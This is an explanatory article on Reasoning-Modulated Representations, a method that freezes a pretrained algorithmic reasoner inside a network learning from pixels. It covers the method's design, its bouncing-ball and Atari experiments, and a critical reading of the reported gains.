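# Reasoning-Modulated Representations: using a pretrained algorithmic reasoner to learn from pixels

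## Why put an algorithm inside a network that learns from pixels?

Reasoning-Modulated Representations (RMR) is a machine-learning method for training a neural network on raw data, such as video, when people already know something about the rules behind it. A small network first learns to imitate those rules on clean, simplified data. The researchers then freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) and place it in the middle of a second network, which learns from pixels. Everything the second network extracts from the images must pass through the pretrained part.

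*Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2022) argues that a network that starts without prior knowledge must relearn things people could have told it, such as laws of physics, and performs worse as a result. Petar Veličković, Matko Bošnjak, Thomas Kipf, Alexander Lerchner, Raia Hadsell, Razvan Pascanu and Charles Blundell posted the first version of the paper on 19 July 2021 and presented it five days later at an online workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The revised version appeared in the proceedings of the first Learning on Graphs Conference, held on 9–12 December 2022.

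"Reasoning-Modulated Representations" gives the example of a video of ten bouncing balls, where the task is to predict the next frame. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, but 20 numbers are enough to describe the scene, two coordinates for each ball. Two successive sets of positions give the velocities, and a short program for motion and collisions can then work out where the balls go next.

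The obvious plan is to extract the positions (the abstract input x̄) from the pixels of a frame (the natural input x), run the physics on them with an algorithm A to get an abstract output, and draw that output as the next frame (the natural output y).

Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues listed this plan's requirements on their workshop poster. Getting positions from pixels requires either prior knowledge of the right abstraction or a massive dataset that pairs frames with true positions. Running the physics requires an exactly correct algorithm, which may not be available in practice. Drawing the new frame requires either another massive paired dataset or a differentiable renderer, a drawing program that lets you compute derivatives through it. Training needs these derivatives because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change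 the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. That calculation has to run backwards through every stage, and an ordinary drawing program blocks it.

These demands are easy to meet for bouncing balls, because a simulator is simple to write and can generate as many pairs as needed. They are harder to meet when the right abstraction is less obvious than a list of positions.

### The algorithmic bottleneck

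A natural compromise is to have a neural network estimate the positions and pass them to an exact algorithm. This removes the need for paired data, provided gradients can pass through the algorithm, which existing techniques make possible. In the short position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) argued that this compromise has its own flaw, which they called the algorithmic bottleneck. The network still has to compress rich data into the few numbers the algorithm accepts, and the algorithm treats those numbers as exact. If there is too little training data to estimate them well, the algorithm correctly solves a problem that differs from the real one.

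Veličković and Blundell take their illustration from *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, a then-secret report for the US Air Force. In it, Harris and Ross (1955) estimated how much traffic the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe could carry, with a view to bombing them. They treated the network as a graph of 44 nodes joined by 105 links, and gave each link a single number for its capacity. Veličković and Blundell describe the nodes as junctions, but according to Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, they were administrative divisions of the railway, because junctions would have made the graph too detailed. Harris and Ross found a flow of 163,000 tons, and a set of links whose removal would stop the flow and whose capacities also added up to 163,000 tons. No flow can exceed the capacity of such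 a cut, so theirs was provably the largest possible.

It was optimal only for those 105 numbers. To estimate a capacity, a specialist had to weigh gradients and curves, the condition of the locomotives, the skill of the crews, the weather, repair facilities and more. Harris and Ross called this work "to a considerable extent, an art". They also rejected a more exact method of solution, partly because "sufficiently accurate data could not be obtained to justify such detail" (quoted by Schrijver).

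The railway example supports the bottleneck argument better than the ball example does, because reducing a stretch of track to a single capacity figure discards nearly everything about it, while very little is lost by describing ten balls with 20 coordinates. The ball example still shows the problem of error. If the network misplaces a ball by a pixel or two, the simulated collision sends it off at the wrong angle, and the error carries into every later collision.

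Veličković and Blundell proposed avoiding this bottleneck by replacing the algorithm with a neural network that carries out the same kind of computation on long vectors. In their tutorial *Developing Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković, Deac and Dudzik (2022) argued that when one component of a long vector is badly predicted, the others can make up for it. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because many of the components may depend on the same mistaken guess.

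### How a network can imitate an algorithm

These networks have an encoder that maps the input to vectors, a processor that computes on those vectors, and a decoder that maps the results to an output. The processor works in a vector space called the latent space. During training, the network learns what the coordinates of this space represent, since they have no preassigned meaning.

For the processor, researchers in this field mostly use a graph neural network, and specifically a message passing neural network. Every node of a graph holds a vector. In one step, each node u receives a message from each neighbour v, combines the messages in a way that does not depend on their order (a sum, an average or a maximum), and updates its own vector:

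h_u ← U( h_u, ⊕_v M(h_u, h_v, e_vu) )

Here h_u is the vector at node u, e_vu describes the link from v to u, M and U are small learned functions, and ⊕ is the combining operation.

Now compare the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a textbook method for finding shortest paths from a source node. Every node u stores d_u, the shortest distance found so far, which begins at zero for the source and infinity for the rest. One step of the algorithm is

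d_u ← min( d_u, min_v (d_v + w_vu) )

where w_vu is the length of the link from v to u. Say a node's current distance is 9, and it has one neighbour at distance 3 over a link of length 4 and another at distance 5 over a link of length 1. The neighbours offer routes of length 7 and 6, so the node's distance drops to 6. The formulas have the same shape. The stored distance plays the part of the node's vector, adding the link length is the message, taking the smallest offer is the combining operation, and comparing it with the old distance is the update. A network built this way only has to learn a few simple functions, because the flow of information is already right.

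Bouncing balls can be modelled the same way, with each ball as a node and an edge between every pair. Messages along the edges can then carry the effect of one ball on another.

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) showed how much the match between network and algorithm matters. They trained several networks to imitate Bellman-Ford on 20-node graphs, then tested how often each network picked the correct neighbour as the previous node on the shortest path to a given node. A network that combined messages by taking the maximum, which is equivalent to taking a minimum once the signs are flipped, was right 96.8% of the time on 20-node graphs and 88.8% on 100-node graphs. One that averaged the messages was right 93.2% of the time on 20-node graphs but only 43.9% on 100-node graphs. Supervising the intermediate steps also helped. When the maximum network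 was trained to predict only the previous node, and not the algorithm's running distances, its accuracy on the larger graphs was 78.8%.

Part of the theory behind this comes from *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019), which introduced the term "algorithmic alignment" for the fit between a network's structure and a reasoning process. It attributed the success of graph neural networks to the resemblance between many reasoning tasks and dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller problems, as Bellman-Ford does. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) questioned whether anyone had demonstrated the link between graph neural networks and dynamic programming, and they used category theory to make it precise.

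More recently, *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proved that a graph neural network can learn to execute Bellman-Ford without error. But that network works on individual bits, so one step of the algorithm may take several rounds of message passing, and the precision of its numbers limits the size of the graphs it can handle.

An ordinary processor learns its algorithm only approximately, and the approximation can be poor. Veličković told Zeta Alpha in August 2022 that networks tested on a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms lost half their performance on inputs larger than those they had trained on.

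### The blueprint

Veličković and Blundell used the name neural algorithmic reasoning (NAR) for the building of networks that execute algorithms, and gave a recipe for putting such networks to work on natural data:

1. Train a reasoner on abstract data. Generate synthetic inputs x̄, run the algorithm A on them, and train an encoder f, a processor P and a decoder g together until g(P(f(x̄))) ≈ A(x̄).
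2. Build a new encoder f̃ and a new decoder g̃ for natural data. The encoder must produce vectors of the size that P accepts, and the decoder must accept vectors of the size that P produces.
3. Swap f̃ and g̃ in for f and g, and train them on natural data until g̃(P(f̃(x))) ≈ y. Keep P frozen, so that its weights no longer change.

Gradients still pass through the processor P when it is frozen, so the error in the final prediction can train the new encoder, f̃, to produce vectors that P turns into something useful. In effect, f̃ replaces the railway specialist, but it can pass on a long vector, while the specialist had to reduce everything to one number.

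This relaxes all the requirements of the obvious plan. Nobody has to pair frames with positions, because the encoder learns from the error in the predicted frame, and the true next frame comes from the video. Training like this, without human labels, is called self-supervised learning. The decoder replaces the renderer. The algorithm doesn't have to describe the data perfectly, because the trainable parts on either side of P can adapt to its errors. However, someone still has to know which algorithm is relevant and have clean data for the first step.

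According to the poster, P is frozen to "retain the semantics of its mapping". If training on pixels could change P, nothing would ensure that it kept computing the algorithm. But freezing fixes only the weights. The new encoder may give P vectors quite unlike those it received in the first step, and nothing guarantees that P computes anything like A on them.

### Why not just run the algorithm?

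Reviewers have raised this question about the whole field. In *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Veličković quotes one who was "just not sure that this research should even exist". Veličković concedes the central point, that no network will ever execute an algorithm better than the algorithm itself on clean inputs, but argues that imitating one is useful in other circumstances. Sometimes speed matters more than avoiding a few mistakes. For example, a network that proposes configurations for computer networks ran up to 490 times faster than the previous best method, while satisfying over 90% of the constraints on average. Sometimes the algorithm needs information that nobody has at the time, and a network modelled on the algorithm can still benefit from its structure.

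The answer relevant to RMR is that classical algorithms need structured inputs, which real problems often don't supply. Veličković writes that a computer scientist asked for the best route from A to B will assume a graph with a length on every link. Real traffic doesn't come as such a graph, and "best" might mean cheapest or least polluting. Similarly, pixels don't come with a list of ball positions. This partly answers the reviewer, but a learned encoder could instead produce inputs for the exact algorithm. The case for RMR over that alternative depends on the bottleneck argument. Experiments are needed to test whether the bottleneck hurts performance more than an imperfect imitation of the algorithm does.

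The earliest such experiments were in planning. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) pretrained a processor on a classical planning algorithm, froze it, and placed it inside an agent that learns to play games and control simple machines. Veličković and Blundell cite that agent as an exact instance of their blueprint.

A planning agent needs something like the algorithm's answer to decide what to do. RMR instead uses the processor to influence the representation, meaning the vectors the encoder produces from an image. If those vectors must pass through a module pretrained on how balls move, training encourages the encoder to arrange them around balls and motion. This influence is why the name includes "modulated".

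In the Gradient essay, Veličković lists RMR among four published successes of the NAR blueprint but does not discuss it further. He also makes the blueprint less strict, writing that whether to keep P frozen depends on the circumstances and that P may even have no trainable weights.

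## How is the reasoner trained and inserted?

The physics of bouncing balls is easy to write down. Veličković and colleagues also test on the Atari 2600, a games console with 128 bytes of working memory. Here the algorithm A is the game's own program, which computes the next contents of memory from the current contents and the player's input. The network isn't given the program's rules and has to learn them from recordings of the memory before and after each move.

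Memory is a good abstract input because programmers stored the important parts of the game's state there. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) identifies, from annotated code for 22 games, bytes that hold character positions, the clock state or the current room number.

### Stage one: learning how the memory changes

The recordings have to cover a game well, and an agent that presses buttons at random may never get past the opening. Veličković and colleagues therefore took their data from the agent that Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues presented in *Agent57* (2020). It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It has 32 policies (rules for choosing actions), which range from very exploratory to purely score-seeking. Each policy played three episodes of each game, to imitate human players of varying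 skill. That gives 96 episodes per game, 48 for training and 48 for validation. Each game gets its own network.

Each recorded step consists of the memory x̄, the action a and the resulting memory ȳ. The full set of arrays is:

| Array | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x̄ | memory before the action, in bits | 128 × 8 |
| o | address of each byte, as a row with a single 1 | 128 × 128 |
| a | action, as a vector with a single 1 | 18 |
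| z | latent state, one slot per byte | 128 × 64 |
| α | encoded action, shared by all slots | 64 |
| z′ | latent state after processing | 128 × 64 |
| μ | mask: which bytes change | 128 |
| ȳ | memory after the action, in bits | 128 × 8 |

Five equations connect them:

z = W^f x̄ + U^f o + b^f

α = W^a a + b^a

z′ = P(z + α) + z + α

μ = σ(W^μ z′ + b^μ)

ȳ = (W^g z′ + b^g) ⊙ 1[μ > 0.5]

W, U and b are learned weights. The function σ maps a number to a value between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the last factor is 1 where the mask exceeds 0.5 and 0 elsewhere.

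The first equation is the encoder f. It applies the same weights to every byte and then adds a learned vector that is different for each address. The processor P needs this vector because message passing treats all slots alike, so shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. That works for ten interchangeable balls, but the meaning of a byte depends on its address. The bits 00000101 might represent five lives at one address and a paddle position at another, and P could not distinguish the two without the address vector.

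The processor P is a message passing neural network over the fully connected graph, so each slot receives a message from each of the other 127. That is 16,256 messages per step, and the number grows with the square of the number of slots. In return, nobody has to know beforehand which bytes affect which. A three-layer network computes the messages. The action goes to every slot, since a press of the joystick may affect any of them. (The equations add α to the slots, while another appendix of the same paper describes joining it on as extra entries.)

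The network predicts a mask because most bytes stay the same from one step to the next. Copying the old memory is a strong prediction in many games, and without a mask the network would spend much of its training learning to copy. With the mask, it first predicts which bytes change and then predicts their new values. As printed, the last equation sets all the other bytes to zero. Since the mask is supposed to mark the bytes to overwrite, a working version has to copy the rest from x̄.

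The cut-off at 0.5 would block gradients, but this does little harm in training because the recordings show which bytes changed. The mask can be trained directly on these changes, and the true mask can replace the predicted one while the rest of the network trains, a substitution called teacher forcing. The training error for the contents is binary cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong bit more heavily the more confident the prediction was.

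The encoder f and decoder g are deliberately weak. If f were a deep network, it could compute much of the next memory state itself and leave P with little to do. Stage one would still succeed, but stage two discards f and g, so what they had learned about the game would be lost. Veličković and colleagues had already used linear encoders and decoders for this reason in their Bellman-Ford networks. With a linear f and g, any effect that depends on two bytes at once has to come from P. Where linear layers are too weak for the data, the RMR paper recommends taking care that the encoder and decoder don't overpower the processor.

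Atari is easy in one respect because the emulator supplies realistic memory states. In other tasks, a builder often knows the algorithm but not its typical inputs. For example, they may know that a task requires sorting but not how many objects there will be. Veličković and colleagues suggest sampling inputs from a generic random distribution in such cases, provided the training encourages the processor to extrapolate.

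Their evidence comes from the planning agent of Deac and colleagues, whose processor learned on random graphs and still helped in Atari games. Graphs that roughly approximate the real distribution may work better. Deac and colleagues also trained a processor on graphs that crudely imitate the task of balancing a pole on a cart, then reused it on other tasks. The average score rose from −353 to −245 on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and from −186 to −169 on MountainCar, where a car must rock its way out of a valley. The crude graphs made no real difference on the pole task itself. These are averages over five runs with a wide spread, so they are only weak evidence that the crude graphs helped.

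### Stage two: learning from the screen

Veličković and colleagues then freeze P and replace f with f̃, an encoder for pixels. They reuse the convolutional network of Anand and colleagues, which scans the picture with small learned filters, and add a layer that outputs 128 groups of m feature maps, one group per slot. A feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that records where on the screen some pattern appears. If each map measures h by w, every slot has m × h × w numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 64. The result is a 128 × 64 array, the size P takes as input.

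The new decoder g̃ is a single linear layer with 64 outputs per slot. It doesn't draw a picture. The natural output is the latent state of the next frame, so training aims for

g̃(P(f̃(x), a)) ≈ f̃(y)

where y is the frame that follows x after action a. The encoder appears on both sides, which creates an obvious way to cheat. If f̃ maps every frame to the same vector, the next state is trivial to predict.

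A contrastive loss prevents this by also requiring different frames to have different representations. The one in RMR comes from Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, who call their method C-SWM. They adapted it from a technique for storing facts as vectors, in which the vector for a subject plus the vector for a relation should land near the vector for the object. In C-SWM a state plus the effect of an action should land near the next state. For K slots the loss is

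H = (1/K) Σ_k d( p^k, z_{t+1}^k )

H̃ = (1/K) Σ_k d( z̃_t^k, z_{t+1}^k )

L = H + max(0, γ − H̃)

Here z_{t+1} is the encoded next frame, p is the prediction of that frame, and d is a constant times the squared distance between two vectors. H is the prediction error. The vector z̃_t encodes a negative, which is a frame drawn at random from the recordings, and H̃ measures how far z̃_t lies from the true next state. C-SWM obtains p by adding a predicted change, T, to the encoded current frame. RMR replaces this p with its own prediction, g̃(P(f̃(x), a)).

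Kipf and colleagues set the margin γ to 1. With that margin, an encoder that maps everything to one point has H = 0 and H̃ = 0, so its loss is 1. An encoder with a prediction error of 0.1 and negatives at a distance of 0.6 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the negatives are at 1.4 instead, the second term is zero and the loss is 0.1, and moving them further away doesn't reduce it.

The maximum covers only the second term, and this matters. Kipf and colleagues also tried max(0, γ + H − H̃), which a network can probably reduce just by making all its vectors longer. In a grid world with five movable objects, the model trained with the original loss identified the correct state ten steps ahead 99.9% of the time, while its best result with the alternative was 18.7%.

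According to Kipf and colleagues, a network trained to predict the next picture can ignore a bullet, which is tiny but determines what happens next, and spend its capacity on a detailed background that never changes, because its error is measured in pixels. A contrastive loss avoids this problem but can also lead a network to ignore objects that matter. In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) kept two of the five objects in the grid world still during each episode, and accuracy at ten steps fell from 100% to 12%. Two objects can occupy 600 different pairs of squares, so their positions were nearly always enough to tell one episode from another. Random negatives mostly came from other episodes, so the network learned where the fixed objects were and ignored the ones that moved. Drawing half the negatives from the same episode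 brought accuracy back to 95%.

RMR uses C-SWM's loss unchanged, and its frozen processor P offers no obvious protection against this failure. P enters the loss only through H, since the other term compares two encoder outputs, and a feature that never changes is very easy to predict.

After training, the processor P and g̃ are usually discarded, and only the encoder f̃ is kept for later tasks. The encoder therefore runs no algorithm, and the processor's information about the game can affect it only through the gradients during training.

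### The bouncing-balls version

For the balls, Veličković and colleagues recorded positions and short videos from a physics simulator. The abstract input is each ball's coordinates in the last three states, six numbers in total, from which its velocity can be estimated. A linear encoder maps these numbers to a 128-dimensional vector. The processor then runs two rounds of message passing between all pairs of balls, so one ball can influence another through a third. A linear decoder predicts each ball's next two coordinates, and the training loss is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions.

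In the second stage the input is three frames, and the encoder has to find the balls. C-SWM's approach of giving each slot its own feature map works badly here, because a plain convolutional network cannot separate several copies of the same object. RMR instead uses Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into a set of feature vectors that also encode their location. The slots start as random vectors. Over three rounds, the method scores how well each feature vector i matches each slot j, and converts the scores M into shares:

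attn_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

The sum runs over the slots, so each part of the image is divided among them in shares that add up to 1. If one slot takes more of a ball, the others get less. Each slot then averages the image features, weighted by its shares, and uses the result to update itself through a small learned function that all slots share. Random starting points break the tie between identical balls. The slots are interchangeable, so any of them can hold any ball, which matches a processor that doesn't depend on their order.

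RMR runs Slot Attention on each frame separately, joins the results and passes them through a linear layer to get 128 numbers per ball. This works only if a given slot holds the same ball in all three frames. If two balls swap slots between frames, the joined vector will show a jump that never happened. Later systems such as *SAVi* process video directly. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that *SAVi* keeps its slots consistent over time by predicting how the pixels move.

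A broadcast decoder copies each slot's vector to every point of a grid, adds the coordinates, and draws that slot's picture along with a mask. The masks determine how the pictures combine into one frame. The loss is the pixel error that Kipf and colleagues warned about, but it is less of a risk here because the frames show little besides the balls. Real images are harder, and *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing Slot Attention methods as overly sensitive to low-level features. *QASA* (2026) describes a successor, DINOSAUR, that reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision model instead of pixels.

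### Can the encoder reach inputs that the processor understands?

In stage one, each slot of the Atari processor received at most 256 distinct vectors before the action was added, because a byte has 256 possible values. Since f is linear, these vectors all lie in an eight-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional space. The pixel encoder can output any point in the full space, and the contrastive loss does not push its outputs towards the slice. Training f̃ to match f(x̄) would do this, but it would require frames paired with memory states, which RMR is designed to do without. Some bytes may also have no visible effect on the screen, in which case no encoder could recover them from the pixels.

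Letting P adapt would make the encoder's task easier. But Deac and colleagues froze their P because gradients from the agent's training could "displace" it, and they could not easily correct it without knowing the environment's true rules.

They also tested whether an encoder can adapt to a frozen processor. Their processor had learned value iteration, which computes how much future reward each state is worth. On 8-by-8 mazes, where the true values are easy to calculate, they tried to predict those values from the agent's vectors with a linear formula. The formula explained about 85% of the variation in the values when given the vectors entering the processor, and almost all of it when given the vectors leaving it. So the encoder had learned to produce inputs the processor could use, although it had already computed much of the value information itself. The result comes from small mazes and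 an agent trained on reward, so it may not hold for 128 slots trained with a contrastive loss.

### A path around the processor

RMR lets information bypass the pretrained processor, although Veličković and colleagues describe it as "forcing" representations through the processor. Their third equation, z′ = P(z + α) + z + α, includes a skip connection that adds the processor's input to its output. They write that this is to "promote a model-free path". The agent of Deac and colleagues has a similar route, since the part that chooses actions receives the encoder's vector as well as the processor's.

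An algorithm may describe only part of the data, and the skip connection lets the rest through. It also makes "no change" the default, so P only has to compute the change, much as T does in C-SWM.

In stage one the skip connection around P is fairly harmless, because the layers on either side of P are linear and cannot combine information from different bytes. In stage two the encoder is a deep network that sees the whole screen. The paper gives the equation for the abstract pipeline but writes the natural one only as g̃(P(f̃(x), a)), which doesn't show whether P keeps its skip connection. If it does, f̃ can favour features that barely change between frames, and the skip connection will carry them past the processor. The prediction error would then be small whatever P had learned. P's output would still affect the prediction, because it is part of the sum and a linear g̃ cannot generally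 cancel it. But the encoder can adapt by keeping that output from harming the prediction, without using the algorithm.

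## What gains did the experiments show?

### Bouncing balls

Veličković and colleagues trained two versions of the bouncing-balls network. In one, the processor P had already learned the physics from coordinates and stayed frozen. In the other, P learned from the video along with the rest of the network. Averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, the version with the frozen processor predicted frames with a mean squared error of 7.94 ± 0.41 (×10⁻⁴), about 16% lower than the other version's 9.47 ± 0.24. The gap is much larger than the spread between runs, but three runs is a small sample. Their 2021 poster has the same averages but gives the frozen-processor version's spread as 0.31.

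If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of this size is like getting three or four of a frame's 4,096 pixels completely wrong and the rest exactly right. Both networks therefore predict the next frame well, and RMR is slightly better.

### Reading the game's memory from the encoder

The Atari version doesn't draw frames, so it needs a different measure. Veličković and colleagues use a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the encoder's output. They freeze the trained encoder, run it on game frames, and join its 128 slots into one list of 8,192 numbers. For each bit of the console's memory, they train a classifier to predict the bit from a weighted sum of those numbers. A weighted sum can't do much processing, so a high score means that the encoder's output already contains the information in an accessible form. The probe needs frames paired with memory states, which RMR is meant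 to avoid, but these pairs can't influence the encoder because it is frozen.

The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the predicted 1s are correct) with recall (how many of the true 1s the probe finds):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correctly predicted 1s, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames have a given bit set to 1. If the probe predicts 1 for 80 frames and is right about 60 of them, it makes 20 false alarms and 40 misses, so its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, but a probe that always predicts 0 would have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero.

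The scores cover only bytes with high entropy, whose values are hard to guess in advance, because bytes that rarely change would make the test too easy. This follows Anand and colleagues, who dropped every variable with an entropy below 0.6 from their Atari probes.

The baseline labelled C-SWM in the results is RMR's own network with P unfrozen, trained with C-SWM's loss, rather than the model Kipf and colleagues published. This makes the comparison cleaner because both sides have the same encoder and number of slots. Kipf and colleagues tested their model on only two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, and measured how often its predicted next state was closer to the true one than to any other. The probe measures the encoder instead, so it can't show whether RMR predicts the next state of an Atari game any better.

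### How large are the Atari gains?

To choose a processor, Veličković and colleagues compared message passing in stage one with a plain multilayer network and with Deep Sets, which pools all the slots instead of sending messages between pairs. Message passing predicted memory best in 17 of 24 games, so they used it throughout stage two.

They then trained RMR and the baseline 20 times on each game. For each seed, both models received identical batches of data, which let the researchers compare the runs in pairs. They used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the 20 differences by size, to check whether one model's wins outweighed the other's by more than chance would explain. RMR was significantly better on 15 games and significantly worse on one, Pitfall!. There was no significant difference on the other eight.

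| Game | Baseline F1 | RMR F1 | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.E.R.O. | 0.729 | 0.779 | +0.050 | < 0.00001 |
| Space Invaders | 0.719 | 0.761 | +0.042 | < 0.00001 |
| Yars' Revenge | 0.715 | 0.751 | +0.036 | < 0.00001 |
| Video Pinball | 0.724 | 0.745 | +0.021 | < 0.00001 |
| Breakout | 0.836 | 0.852 | +0.016 | < 0.00001 |
| Pong | 0.750 | 0.762 | +0.012 | 0.001 |
| River Raid | 0.762 | 0.764 | +0.002 | 0.032 |
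| Battlezone | 0.592 | 0.589 | −0.003 | 0.056 |
| Pitfall! | 0.626 | 0.603 | −0.023 | < 0.00001 |
| Mean of all 24 games | 0.704 | 0.714 | +0.010 | |

Most of the gains are small, with a median of 0.006. H.E.R.O., Space Invaders and Yars' Revenge together account for more than half of the net improvement. On River Raid, a paired test over 20 seeds detected a difference of only 0.002, which would hardly matter to anyone using the encoder.

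Encoders can differ by much more than 0.01. In the experiments of Anand and colleagues, an untrained encoder averaged 0.44, the best unsupervised method 0.68, and an encoder trained on the correct answers 0.82. These scores can't be compared directly with RMR's, because Anand and colleagues predicted whole bytes and used frames from random play.

Some of the gains are still very consistent. On seven games, RMR's p-value was below 0.00001, which with 20 pairs is possible only if it won on at least 18 seeds. The weaker wins are less secure because the p-values are one-sided, and for games where RMR lost they must refer to the opposite direction. A two-sided test would double them, and five of the 15 wins would then miss the usual threshold of 0.05: Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and River Raid. That would leave ten wins against one loss, which still favours RMR.

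Veličković and colleagues also probed the internal vectors of Agent57, the game-playing agent that had collected their data. These vectors scored below the contrastive baseline on every game and averaged 0.526, about 0.18 lower than the baseline. Freezing a pretrained processor added a further 0.01 to the baseline's average. The researchers attribute Agent57's lower scores to its training for reward, which they think leads an agent to keep information about what it can control and filter out the background.

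### Pitfall! changed sides

The 2021 experiments covered 19 games, with five seeds per game. RMR was significantly better than the baseline on 12 games and indistinguishable from it on the other seven. The 12 games are 63% of the total, almost the same share as in 2022.

Pitfall! was one of the 12, but by 2022 it was the only significant loss. Bad luck with the seeds is unlikely to explain the change. With only five pairs, a win is significant under the test used in 2022 only if RMR wins all five. In 2022 RMR lost on at least 18 of 20 seeds, and a model that loses that often will almost never win five times in a row. Something else about the experiment probably changed between the versions. The result for a single game may therefore depend on details of the set-up, and the overall share of wins is more reliable than any single game's result.

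### What the probe rewards

The probe's targets are memory bits. RMR's processor, P, was trained on memory bits in stage one, while the baseline had no training on them. If P leads the encoder to arrange information the way the console's memory does, RMR's score will rise whether or not that arrangement is useful for anything else.

Probing the encoder for what the game's memory holds is a reasonable but narrow test. An encoder that misses this information would be a poor basis for playing the game. Veličković and colleagues call the probe a proxy for the encoder's quality, but they don't report using the encoder for the later tasks it is meant to serve, such as training an agent to play.

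One average per game also doesn't show which bits improved. Anand and colleagues reported scores for each variable. In Boxing, an earlier contrastive method, CPC, scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.04 on the opponent's vertical position. Encoding the clock alone can largely satisfy the contrastive loss, much as encoding the motionless objects did in the grid world. A gain of 0.01 in RMR's average could come from better object positions or from better counters, which would matter differently to a player.

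### Processors from other games

Veličković and colleagues also tested every processor on every game, to address another possible objection that RMR benefits from "privileged information" because the game is known in advance and the processor has already been trained on its memory. For example, they froze a processor trained on Pong's memory and used it while training a new encoder on frames of Seaquest. With 24 games, this gives 576 combinations, including the 24 in which the two games match.

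RMR was significantly better than the baseline in 64.6% of the combinations, no different in 33.7% and worse in 1.7%. Those percentages correspond to 372, 194 and 10 combinations. Subtracting the 24 matching pairs gives a more revealing comparison:

| Processor trained on | Combinations | RMR better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 24 | 15 | 62.5% |
| A different game | 552 | 357 | 64.7% |

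A processor from a different game helps about as often as one from the same game, and by about as much. The average relative gain in F1 is about 1.4% in both cases. Pitfall! lowers the same-game average, and without it the averages are 1.6% for the same game and 1.4% for a different one.

The same pattern holds for individual games. All 24 processors raised the score on Space Invaders, by between 3.1% and 8.4%. The game's own processor raised it by 5.7%, and four others raised it more. On H.E.R.O., the processor from Private Eye gave a gain of 9%, compared with 6.8% from H.E.R.O.'s own processor. On Pitfall!, the game's own processor lowered the score by 3.6%, the worst result of the 24, while 19 of the other 23 raised it slightly.

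This answers the objection about privileged information, because RMR evidently doesn't require knowing the target game in advance. But it also raises a problem for the idea behind the method, because if knowledge of a game's rules helped, the right rules should help more than the wrong ones. Veličković and colleagues interpret the result as showing that memory recordings of unknown origin can be valuable. The processors may share something general about how the console updates its memory, or they may help for a reason that has little to do with memory. The transfer results alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

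Veličković and colleagues also grouped the games by how they behave as donors, whose processors are used for other games, and as recipients of those processors. They observe that the strongest recipients, including Yars' Revenge, H.E.R.O., Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asteroids, tend to involve shooting. In the weakest recipients, River Raid, Berzerk, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man and Pitfall!, characters can move across most of the screen and the model has more possible coordinates to represent.

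The pattern involving shooting games is not consistent. River Raid and Berzerk are also shooting games, and Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes, gained 3.4% on average, about three times as much as Asteroids. The free-movement explanation is more plausible, but Veličković and colleagues describe all of these observations as preliminary.

Veličković and colleagues single out Montezuma's Revenge, Yars' Revenge, Q*Bert and Venture as donors. These games have large, abrupt changes, such as when the player enters a new room, so their processors may have learned from more varied transitions. Montezuma's Revenge fits this explanation well, since its processor gave other games an average gain of 2.1%, the highest of any donor. Venture's processor gave 1.3%, slightly below the donor average. The researchers add that Yars' Revenge draws a picture of the console's memory on the screen.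 This might help the game as a recipient, because an encoder could read the memory directly from the pixels, but it can't explain why the game is a good donor, since processors learn from memory without the screen.

Battlezone, Pong, Breakout and Skiing form a group of donors, and the paper's explanation is that all four restrict movement to one axis. As a recipient, Battlezone gained nothing from its own processor, and its loss was close to being the second significant one.

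### Does a smaller latent space hurt?

According to the bottleneck argument, performance will drop if information has to pass through too few numbers. Veličković and colleagues tested this by shrinking the Atari network's latent vectors, which normally have 64 numbers per slot. Scores fell as the vectors got smaller.

This result is expected if the argument is right, but it would probably happen anyway. The probe takes the same vectors as input, so a smaller latent space also gives it fewer numbers to use. An encoder could score lower on this test even if P handled the smaller vectors perfectly well.

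A more direct test, on bouncing balls, used an Interaction Network, an earlier type of graph network for simulating physics, and forced the information through the balls' coordinates. The network's error was 341.40 (×10⁻⁴), about 43 times RMR's. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is like getting 140 pixels completely wrong, or 14 per ball.

An error that large in predicting the next frame suggests that the network often failed to find the balls at all, rather than making small position errors that grew over later collisions. This is still a failure of the coordinate approach, because part of its difficulty is learning to locate objects through such a narrow channel. But the factor of 43 is little evidence of how an exact simulator would perform with a well-trained detector in front of it.

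### Data efficiency

The 2021 abstract presented RMR as a route to data-efficient representation learning, in which a network should need fewer examples to reach a given quality. The published abstract omits "data-efficient" and describes the representation learning as "grounded in algorithmic priors".

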